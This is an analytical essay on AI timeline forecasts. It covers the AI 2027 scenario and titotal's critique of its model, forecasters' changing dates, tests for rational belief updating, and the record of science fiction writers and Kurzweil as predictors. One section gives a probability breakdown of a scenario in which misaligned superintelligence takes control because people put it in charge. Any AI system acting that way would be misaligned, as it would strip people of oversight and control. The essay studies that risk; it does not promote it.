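The exception is how much AI speeds up AI research, because the rest of the story depends on it. In the scenario, AI speeds up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggests a similar figure. If Anthropic's progress is now 2 times its old rate, and would be 1.2 times that rate without AI's help, then AI is multiplying it by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). The comparison is rough, since the scenario's figure covers only software research and METR's covers the overall improvement of Anthropic's models. METR's estimate of AI's share is also little more than a guess. But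 this is much better evidence for the disputed part of the story than a SWE-bench score.

### What titotal found in the model

The most detailed criticism of the scenario's models came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* examines the code behind the forecast for superhuman coders. The simpler of the forecast's two methods starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The forecasters set the initial horizon at 15 minutes and the first doubling time at 4.5 months. They gave a probability of about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

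| Doublings | Time horizon | Time needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time needed if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | About 130 working years | 90 months | 40 months |
| 40 | About 140 million working years | 180 months | 44 months |

The total of the shrinking doubling times approaches 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1) but never exceeds it. On this curve, AI becomes able to do infinitely long tasks in under four years, whatever level it starts from. A Reddit user tested this by changing the simulation's starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for superhuman coders was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

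titotal also showed that past data couldn't justify the choice of curve. Two curves fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months at that date. Even the forecasters' "exponential" option grew faster than an exponential, because they had added a speed-up from AI research assistants to every version of the model.

AI 2027 favored a second, more complicated method, which began with the date when AI would master a set of machine-learning research problems. It described fitting a curve to past scores, but titotal found that the code never used that curve and instead used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. A graph that its authors had shared widely to illustrate their forecast had not come from the model.

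Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They apologised for the graph, withdrew one of their arguments for the accelerating curve and agreed to explain the model more clearly. Lifland said the fitted curve had informed the choice of dates, and defended using judgment where data are lacking. Both maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that their timelines model was still the best available. The updated model gave a roughly 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

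They also defended the idea behind the curve, arguing that someone who can manage a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 1,000-year one, whereas going from one day to ten may require many. Lifland added that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon effectively infinite, and that steady doubling would never reach that point. titotal replied that the curve takes AI from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, and asked what could cause such a jump when computing power and data would hardly change in that time.

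titotal's case is strongest on how little the model adds to the authors' judgment. Lifland's argument gives a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it doesn't show that the acceleration will come by 2027 or that each doubling will be 10% quicker. The authors have since accepted much of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they list two "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons: nobody knows what length of task corresponds to a fully automated coder, and people disagree strongly about how sharply the curve should bend.

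*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data, which is a fair point given how little data there is. A guess can also be good even if the model behind it is bad. Anyone who gave 2027 extra weight because a simulation seemed to support it should drop that extra weight, but titotal's critique isn't evidence that AI will arrive late.

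The authors now rely most on how much AI speeds up programmers. A reader can work through the simplest version of this method by hand and see how each input changes the date. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation of coding would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the date would be about a year later. If the gain instead took ten months to double, the date would be early 2030. All three inputs are still partly guesswork.

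### Taking a scenario apart

1. List the claims in the story that could each turn out to be false.
2. Mark the ones that the conclusion needs. Delete each claim in turn and see whether the ending could still happen. In *AI 2027* it could survive without the leaked memo, and probably without the theft of Agent-2, but not without misaligned AI.
3. Put a probability on each marked claim, assuming that the earlier ones have come true. This can raise a number a lot. Lifland points out that if AI automates coding very soon, the problem was easier than many people thought, so the later steps will probably be quick too.
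4. Look for other routes to the same ending, put probabilities on those as well, and add up the routes that can't both happen.

Suppose a reader does this for the claim that misaligned AI will take control. She marks four claims: that AI automates AI research, that this leads to superintelligence, that the superintelligence is misaligned, and that people put it in charge anyway.

| Route | Research automated | Superintelligence follows | It is misaligned | People put it in charge | Whole route |
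|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in *AI 2027*: automation by the end of 2027, superintelligence within a year | 30% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 4.5% |
| Automation by the end of 2027, superintelligence later | 30% | 40% | 35% | 60% | 2.5% |
| Automation between 2028 and 2035 | 50% | 80% | 35% | 60% | 8.4% |

She gives the story's own route less than a 5% chance, but its ending about 15%. Suppose someone convinces her that AI research won't be automated by the end of 2027. If she moves all of that 30% to the years 2028 to 2035, the last route rises to 13.4% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.6), so her total hardly falls. If someone instead convinces her that superintelligence has only a 10% chance of being misaligned on any route, her total drops to 4%. So her estimate depends far more on whether people can keep AI aligned than on whether 2027 is the right year.

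## What to make of forecasters who change their dates

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Whether these changes should make a reader trust the latest date less depends on how large they were, what prompted them and whether anyone could have predicted them.

### The AI Futures Project's dates since April 2025

The group has changed its main milestone, so comparing its dates directly can mislead. In April 2025 the milestone was the superhuman coder. In December 2025 the group switched to the slightly easier Automated Coder, and in November 2026 to the harder Superhuman AI Researcher. It uses "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

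| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
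| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AGI dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario.

In December 2025, the group published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes the delay mainly to the assumption that AI would speed up research less before that point. Lifland had also corrected mistakes in the old model and taken account of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Several newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing the old modal year with the new model's output. They also attributed that output to Kokotajlo, although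 it came from Lifland's settings, which gave later dates.

The dates moved earlier again in April 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that METR's revised measurements and several new models all pointed to faster growth in the length of coding tasks AI can complete. They had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to four months and Lifland to 4.5.

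Kokotajlo also made the milestone easier to reach. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. With a four-month doubling time, that change brings the date forward by about six months, a third of his total shift. The change rests on his impression of one model, so it is weaker evidence than METR's measurements.

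In August the AI Futures Project wrote that its timelines "haven't changed much". It had added two ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. Both gave dates similar to the old method's, which made the group somewhat more confident. It also acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

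In August the group also made it clearer that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some members had already been assuming this, but the group's published materials had implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns. Part of the small change in dates since April may therefore come from answering a different question rather than from new evidence.

Less than three months later, METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up its own progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group had also judged in August that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but it now calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of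 the story.

All the forecasters in the group now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's change is the most striking, because in August his median for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030.

### Metaculus and the researcher surveys

Metaculus forecasters have moved their dates much further, though over a longer period. In 2020 their median for general AI was 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. By the time 1,499 people had entered forecasts, it had come forward to April 2030. It then slipped to June 2033 by late October 2025, and came forward to September 2032 in a March 2026 copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

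Metaculus forecasters have also moved their date for "weakly general" AI in both directions. In 2023 they predicted January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date they gave in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. By March 2026 they were predicting April 2028.

In AI Impacts' surveys, the date by which researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years earlier over the next two rounds. Their answers about narrow tasks changed too slowly. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027, and a year later they said 2025, though 80,000 Hours thinks AI could perhaps do it already.

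These groups' forecasts can shift because their membership changes, as well as because people change their minds. Each survey has different respondents, and new people keep joining Metaculus. If enthusiasts join after an impressive product launch, the median can move earlier without anyone having changed their view.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* avoids most of this problem by following 15 forecasters, nearly all of them individuals. Between 2023 and early 2025, most moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who made a new forecast between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier. They were reacting to the same few models and measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

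### When changing a date is a good sign

A forecaster who still gives the same date she gave in 2020, after six years of AI progress, has probably not been paying attention. It is good to change a forecast when new evidence justifies it. But if she can already tell which way next month's news will move her date, she should move it now.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AGI will arrive by 2035. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the next generation of models will impress her enough to raise her estimate to 70%, and a 75% chance that it will disappoint her and she will lower her estimate to 30%. Her forecast is consistent because the weighted average of her possible future estimates is also 40% (0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30). If that average were 50%, she should be saying 50% today.

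A long run of changes in one direction suggests that a forecaster has made too little use of the evidence. Lifland's AGI median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going earlier would have been 1 in 32. He started out assuming that people who work on AI are biased towards early dates, and he may have given up that assumption too slowly.

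The AI Futures Project also records why he made each change, as far as he remembers. He changed his forecast in July 2022 because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending a lot of time with people who had shorter timelines. An outsider should give the 2024 change much less weight, since those people's opinions may already be part of the expert consensus she is consulting.

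FutureSearch's author applies the same rule to his own forecast and admits, "I kind of feel like I know what direction I'm going to update next". If he is right, his published date no longer reflects what he should expect.

A steady drift can be correct, however. Suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe in the next three weeks, and has a 50% chance of making one each week. His chance of winning starts at 12.5%. If he makes no gaffes, it rises week by week to 25%, then 50%, then 100%. Each rise is justified because a gaffe would have sent the probability to zero.

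Forecasts can change just because time passes. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 should lower that a little after each uneventful month, because there is less time left. A forecaster who always thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in the next year will have a median date about 20 years away, and that date will move a year later every year until AGI arrives, without her making any mistake. A drift towards later dates is therefore less suspicious than an equally long drift towards earlier ones, which the passing of time alone can't explain.

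### A test for changing your mind too much

A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake, swinging back and forth with every piece of news. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) worked out how much to expect someone's beliefs to move if they handle evidence correctly.

For an event that either happens or doesn't, we can compare a forecaster's movement with her uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability, p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and zero when she is sure either way. If she is rational, her expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. So, on average, she should change her mind a lot only if she is also becoming much more certain.

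To prove this, let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's. For a rational forecaster, the average value of q is p, so the average of (q − p)² simplifies to the average of q² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q), simplifies to the same expression. Adding up the days extends the result to any longer period.

Two coin tosses illustrate this. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 0.1875 (0.25 × 0.75). If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and movement is 0.0625. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

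Now take an invented forecaster whose probability for some AI milestone by 2030 goes from 30% to 15%, then to 40%, then to 60%:

| Change | Squared change | Uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 0.30 | – | 0.2100 |
| 0.30 to 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |
| 0.15 to 0.40 | 0.0625 | 0.2400 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.0400 | 0.2400 |
| Total | 0.1250 | 0.03 higher than at the start |

Her movement is 0.125, but her uncertainty has gone up by 0.03, which counts as a reduction of −0.03. Her movement therefore exceeds her reduction in uncertainty by 0.155.

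This one path proves very little, because the rule is about averages. She may have received good evidence that happened to point in different directions. Someone who starts at 30% and follows a question until its answer is known should have an average movement of 0.21. Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound implies that her movement can exceed 4.2 (0.21 ÷ 0.05) at most 5% of the time. That bound is loose, but her movement of 0.125 is far below it.

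If she had similar paths on many unrelated questions, bad luck would no longer be a good explanation. She would keep changing her mind without becoming any surer, which is typical of someone who overreacts to news or forgets what she knew. In a 2019 working version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when total movement across the questions is at least 3, which would take 24 paths like hers.

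The questions also have to be independent, which is a serious problem for AI forecasts. If 24 forecasters all move to earlier dates after METR's report and back to later ones in the spring, their revisions are closer to one observation than to 24. It would be better to test the same forecasters on elections, wars and other unrelated subjects.

Augenblick and Rabin did something like this with more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People who changed their forecasts a lot on one event tended to do so on others, so overreaction seems to be partly a personal habit. By contrast, prices in a large sports betting market moved about as much as they should once the researchers filtered out trading noise.

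The test is poor at detecting forecasters who react too slowly. If the forecaster had gone from 30% to 60% in 30 steps of one percentage point, her movement would have been only 0.003. She might have been ignoring evidence for years, or watching something like the politician's campaign.

### From dates to probabilities

This test does not work on median dates. The probability of an event by a fixed year must lie between 0 and 1, but a date or an expected value has no natural limits, so nobody can tell whether a five-year change is too large without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was.

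Kokotajlo's early forecasts show how different the same change of mind can look when expressed as a probability and as a date. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. The AI Futures Project estimates that this corresponds to his median moving from about 2070 to about 2050. A reader would probably find "20 years sooner" far more dramatic than "10 percentage points more likely".

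To convert a series of dates, choose one year and keep it fixed. Then find the two published points on either side of it in each forecast, and estimate the probability between them. Here is the result for Metaculus's general AI question, using the end of 2032 and assuming that probability rises in a straight line between the published points:

| Forecasters so far | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Estimated chance by the end of 2032 |
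|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,499 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 59% |
| 1,741 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 | 51% |
| About 1,800 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | 48% |

In the first row, for example, the end of 2032 is about a third of the way from April 2030 to April 2038, so the estimate is a third of the way from 50% to 75%.

The median moved more than three years later, but the probability fell by only 11 percentage points. Movement between these forecasts was tiny, at about 0.007. The forecasts may have moved more in between, but these figures give no sign that the crowd was overreacting. The median's earlier fall was much larger. If forecasters in 2020 thought AI had the same chance of arriving each year until it did, a median 50 years away implies only about a 16% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2032.

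A straight line between published points can be misleading when they are far apart. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead, one of Lifland's co-authors, gave a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2029 and a 90% chance by January 2050. A straight line between those points gives 52% by January 2030, but Halstead's figure was 60%, because he thought the milestone was more likely to arrive early in that period than late. Forecasters could remove this guesswork by publishing their probabilities for the same few years each time.

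### Did the November update go too far?

Zvi thinks the AI Futures Project moved in the right direction but slightly too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than as a real possibility.

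He also thinks people should have made a large part of this change months ago. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying that AI was speeding up their work, and Zvi points out that about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times for its own acceleration. METR's headline figure of 1.9 was only a little above Anthropic's previous figure of 1.7. Anyone who had trusted Anthropic's figures had little reason to change their mind dramatically in November.

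Those who waited have a partial defence. The 1.5 estimate came out after the group's August update, and Zvi himself accepts that a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview could reasonably explain the data from public models alone. METR added results from unreleased models, which made that explanation less likely, and judged as an outsider that AI caused most of the acceleration. Waiting for a source with less to gain than Anthropic was sensible, but giving the company's own figures no weight until then was less sensible.

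Research on how people use evidence partly supports each of Zvi's complaints. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If METR's report is strong evidence, most readers have probably still not changed their timelines enough, but if it is weak, the people who rewrote theirs within a week have probably changed them too much.

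METR's measurement of faster progress is fairly strong evidence, but its guess about the cause is much weaker, and the forecast depends on both. The group's figure of 1.7 assumes that AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed. If AI accounts for only 40%, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.6 times its old rate without AI, and the figure falls to 1.25 (2 ÷ 1.6).

AI's share could be lower. Naam notes that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other inputs, such as more staff, could still have contributed.

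OpenAI's figures also make it harder to apply METR's result to the whole industry. Mother Jones reports that in November, OpenAI published richer data than METR could, and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure. Its staff still found AI very useful, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. So heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee that a company's models will improve twice as fast. OpenAI's figures make it more likely that something peculiar to Anthropic explains part of METR's result, though they don't refute a forecast that needs only one company to succeed.

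The group's own surprise is another reason for caution. When a model gives something less than a 4% chance and a report then suggests it has happened, either the model or the report could be wrong. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that METR had a 60% chance of reporting an effect this large if it was real, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Someone who started at 4% should end up at 20% (0.024 ÷ 0.12), still thinking the report was probably mistaken. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence and good reason to doubt their model, so they could justify going well above 20%. But several of their November calculations assume METR's figure is correct, so they show when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive if METR is right.

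Waiting until the end of 2027 won't settle the disagreement between Zvi and the group. If the group's "likely" means 65% and Zvi's "somewhat under 50%" means 40%, the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher by then would favour the group by a factor of only 1.6. Its absence would favour Zvi by a factor of 1.7 (0.60 ÷ 0.35). A similar investigation at OpenAI or Google DeepMind could provide stronger evidence sooner. If it also found that AI had greatly sped up progress, Zvi would have reason to move closer to the group. If it found little effect, the group should move its dates later again, and readers shouldn't hold that against it.

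## What science fiction is worth as evidence

People who distrust forecasts like the AI Futures Project's often call them science fiction. In doing so, they mix up whether stories predict the future, whether the people who write them do, and whether a forecast is less believable because it sounds like a story. Stories are very weak evidence about the future, though they can be a good source of ideas. Some science fiction authors have predicted fairly well when writing non-fiction. Sounding like fiction should lower a reader's confidence in a forecast only slightly.

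### Why stories are poor forecasts

Storytellers pick events that will hold an audience. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has asked when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. He thinks this scenario wouldn't be much fun to watch, but that it may be much more probable than one in which human heroes defeat an army of robots.

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that correcting for drama isn't enough, because a story can't express uncertainty. In a parody, he sends a hero into an alien spacecraft with a weapon that has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword, a 20% chance of being a crowbar and a 45% chance of being a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge. A novelist has to choose one outcome even where a forecaster would assign probabilities to several.

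Yudkowsky also objects to using a film as the starting point for a discussion. People who begin by asking whether AI will keep humans in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, have picked one possibility out of an enormous number without evidence for it. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. Suppose something could happen in 1,024 equally likely ways. Eight bits of evidence for one of them raise its probability from 0.1% to 20%, and another five raise it to 89%. Most of the evidence is needed just to find a possibility that deserves attention, a step that people who start from the film skip.

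Yudkowsky thinks people treat science fiction films more like history from another planet. Few believe the films show the future, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Yet people ask, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", as if the war had happened. Yudkowsky has made the same mistake himself. When somebody cited a character in one of Vinge's novels as evidence about brain implants, he indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character didn't exist.

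His evidence for how much films distort people's judgement is thin, mostly anecdotes and experiments in which glimpsing a single word changed people's estimates. Several famous experiments of that type have since failed to replicate. But his main point doesn't depend on this evidence. Hollywood could have made *The Terminator* in 1984 whether or not AI was ever going to be dangerous, so the film's existence is hardly evidence either way.

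People remember the science fiction stories that seem to have predicted the future and forget the rest. Suppose 10,000 stories each contain five inventions, and 1% of those inventions happen to resemble something that later exists. That gives 500 apparent predictions, enough to fill a book about the genre's foresight. Few people write books about the misses. Big Issue describes one that Isaac Asimov liked to recount at his own expense. His story "Everest", which predicted that no climber would conquer the mountain, came out seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit.

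Even science fiction's best predictions can owe more to science than to storytelling. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in *The World Set Free* in 1914, 31 years before Hiroshima. Unlike the real ones, his bombs kept exploding for weeks, and airmen dropped them by hand. The idea of releasing the energy in atoms came from a book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, to which Wells dedicated the novel. A reader in 1914 who wanted to know whether such weapons were possible would have learned more from Soddy's book.

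### Ideas that forecasters might miss

The best argument for taking fiction seriously is that forecasters can give probabilities only to possibilities they have thought of, and fiction can suggest ones they have missed. The science fiction writer Frederik Pohl is usually credited with saying that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not just the car. An analyst in 1900 might have extrapolated car sales accurately without imagining a traffic jam, while a novelist describing a character's drive across town had more reason to think about the other cars on the road.

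Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942) described a way for AI to fail long before any engineer had a robot capable of it. In the story, a robot must obey orders and must also protect itself. When its owner casually sends it to fetch a chemical from a dangerous pool, it ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two rules balance. The robot follows its rules but still fails to do what its owner wanted. The story doesn't help us estimate how often real machines will fail this way.

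Wells's novel was useful in the same way. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the following year. He later said Wells had made him see what a chain reaction could lead to, and he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Szilard learned of a possible consequence from the novel, but his reasons for thinking a chain reaction was possible came from physics.

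Yudkowsky would reply that remembered stories keep people from using their own imaginations. They probably do if people stop at the first story that comes to mind. One precaution is to restate the idea without its characters or plot and look for a reason outside the story to believe it. The idea that a machine may follow an instruction in a way its owner didn't intend is easy to support, because programmers see it happen, while the idea that machines will hate us is harder to support.

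A scenario can also start a useful discussion among people who reject its dates. The Independent quotes Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who disagrees with the timeline in *AI 2027* but thinks the project prompts important discussions about reducing the risks.

### How Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein did

Science fiction writers might still make good predictions when they try to. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research tested this on Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-20th-century science fiction. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the study because he wanted to know whether to trust long-range predictions about AI at all. Choosing writers famous for their stories avoided the usual mistake of studying people who are famous for having been right.

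Arb left out their fiction entirely. It collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and searched them for predictions by computer and by hand. A prediction earned two points if it was clearly right, one if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and none if it was clearly wrong. Arb also rated how hard each one had been:

| Difficulty | What the rating means |
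|---|---|
| 1 | People generally knew it already |
| 2 | Experts agreed on it |
| 3 | Speculative, but in line with a trend |
| 4 | Ahead of the trend, or oddly detailed |
| 5 | Prescient, with no trend to go on |

Asimov got about half of his predictions right, including some that were detailed and far from obvious. Clarke was right about as often, but his successes were less impressive, and many of his predictions concerned the finer points of rocketry. Heinlein got about 35% right. These rates are based mainly on predictions for 30 or more years ahead.

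Heinlein's figure overstates his foresight, because some of his successes were predictions that nobody would do something that is probably impossible, such as travel through time. He also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have conquered it, which guaranteed him one success.

Asimov's 50% is harder to interpret because nobody gave the same task to engineers or newspaper readers at the time, so there is no score to compare his with. It would be a poor score on yes-or-no questions, where tossing a coin would do as well, but few people asked in 1964 to describe the world of 2014 would have got half of a list of specific inventions right.

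A prediction can also be worded so that it is almost impossible to prove wrong. Clarke told the BBC in 1964 that brain surgeons in Edinburgh might one day operate on patients in New Zealand. This showed impressive foresight about remote surgery, but he set no deadline by which the prediction could fail.

The grades depend on the grader too. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an OpenAI model find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had found and gave 7 of those 10 the same score. Its scores were generally harsher. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so graders working independently might agree less often.

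The study shows that a thoughtful writer can sometimes predict developments 50 years ahead, but it doesn't show that science fiction writers are unusually good at this. They can also be too sceptical. In February 2023, Ted Chiang, one of the most admired living science fiction authors, called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG of the web" and cited its failure at sums with larger numbers as evidence that it didn't understand arithmetic. AGI Friday's *Copium Copitatus Omnia Copium* points out that AI learned to do such sums reliably once it could work through them step by step and use tools.

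### How one man's record can be 86% or 7%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made more checkable predictions than most science fiction writers, and several people have graded them. His most famous prediction, which he made in 1999, is that AI will match human intelligence by 2029. Here are some of the grades for his other predictions:

| Grader | Predictions graded | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 of his own | 94% |
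| Kurzweil | 147 of his own | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| Volunteers from the website Youtopia | Statements about 2009 | 30% true or weakly true |
| Dan Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% |

The two volunteer grades come from *Assessing Kurzweil* by Armstrong, who also studied the old AI predictions. He split Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers called 46% of them false or weakly false and couldn't decide about the rest. Armstrong had first graded ten himself and found five at least partly true. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019. These did considerably worse, with more than half clearly false.

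In 2022, the programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The best of those he could score got 10%, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%. Luu gave Kurzweil 7% on the same list of predictions that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited when praising Kurzweil's "stunning" 86%.

Part of the disagreement comes from grading different predictions, but graders can also disagree widely about the same one. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, and then wondered why they counted as two predictions. Here are some defensible ways to grade them:

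| Grading method | Score |
|---|---|
| One prediction, which is right only if both parts are | 0% |
| Two predictions, one wrong and one right | 50% |
| Two predictions on Arb's points system, with a few experimental roads counting as a near miss | 75% (three points out of four) |

Two graders could disagree about Kurzweil's prediction without either being wrong about the facts. A strict grader would say that ordinary local roads were hardly a prediction, since every town already had them, while a lenient one would say that Kurzweil had correctly limited his claim.

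Predictions that depend on each other cause a similar problem. If three predictions can come true only if a fourth does, and all four fail, Kurzweil might count one mistake while his graders count four. The score also depends on how graders treat predictions that come true late. Kurzweil expected solar power to reach a tipping point around 2010, and a commenter on Armstrong's post argued that he deserved credit because it was happening two or three years later.

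Forecasters can also achieve high hit rates by being cautious. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% in Luu's study, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. That takes skill, but it wouldn't have helped anyone in 1990 foresee the web. Luu picked Caplan and the other successful predictors from memory, after finding that everyone on the Wikipedia list had done badly. He acknowledges that this could bias the comparison.

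Luu's explanation of why Kurzweil went wrong is more useful than the percentage. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be growing by more than a year every year, so that people's remaining years would increase as they aged. Luu found that the actual growth was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, an 18-year delay in 15 years. He had started from a figure that was too high and then assumed that growth would accelerate, so anyone shown a rising curve for AI should check the starting figure and the reasons for expecting growth to accelerate.

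Kurzweil seems to have done better on software than on hardware or biology. Another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that computers still don't use the carbon nanotube chips he had predicted for 2019, but that his predictions about speech recognition and live translation had come true in the few years before 2020. His record on lifespans is therefore weaker evidence about his 2029 date for AI than a reader might think. His poor overall grades are still a good reason not to accept that date on his authority.

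### Marcus and the "mumbo jumbo"

The Independent applied Marcus's phrase "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo" to the whole narrative of *AI 2027*. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus used it about one step, the arrival of an AI called Agent-3 after breakthroughs in memory and "neuralese recurrence", which lets a model process information without converting it to words. He did call the scenario as a whole "a work of fiction, not a work of science".

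His reasons are easier to assess than his label. He objected that the scenario never explains how anyone builds each new AI and ignores a long history of broken promises, such as driverless cars for everyone by 2017. He also calculated that if the story needs eight independent things to happen, each with a 5% chance, its overall chance is about 1 in 26 billion (0.05⁸).

That figure depends almost entirely on the 5% chance given to each step, which Marcus made up and called generous. At 50% per step the answer is 1 in 256, and at 80% it is about 1 in 6. The steps also aren't independent, and other routes could lead to much the same ending.

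Nobody can grade the Agent-3 step yet, because the story puts it in March 2027. Marcus was probably right that reliable AI agents would not be doing much to advance AI research by the end of 2025. But he also thought that systems like Agent-1 would probably remain demonstrations for years, "still being debugged". By August 2026 Anthropic's AI was writing most of the code the company added to its products. METR's October estimate, though uncertain, suggests AI was also making a large difference to research there.

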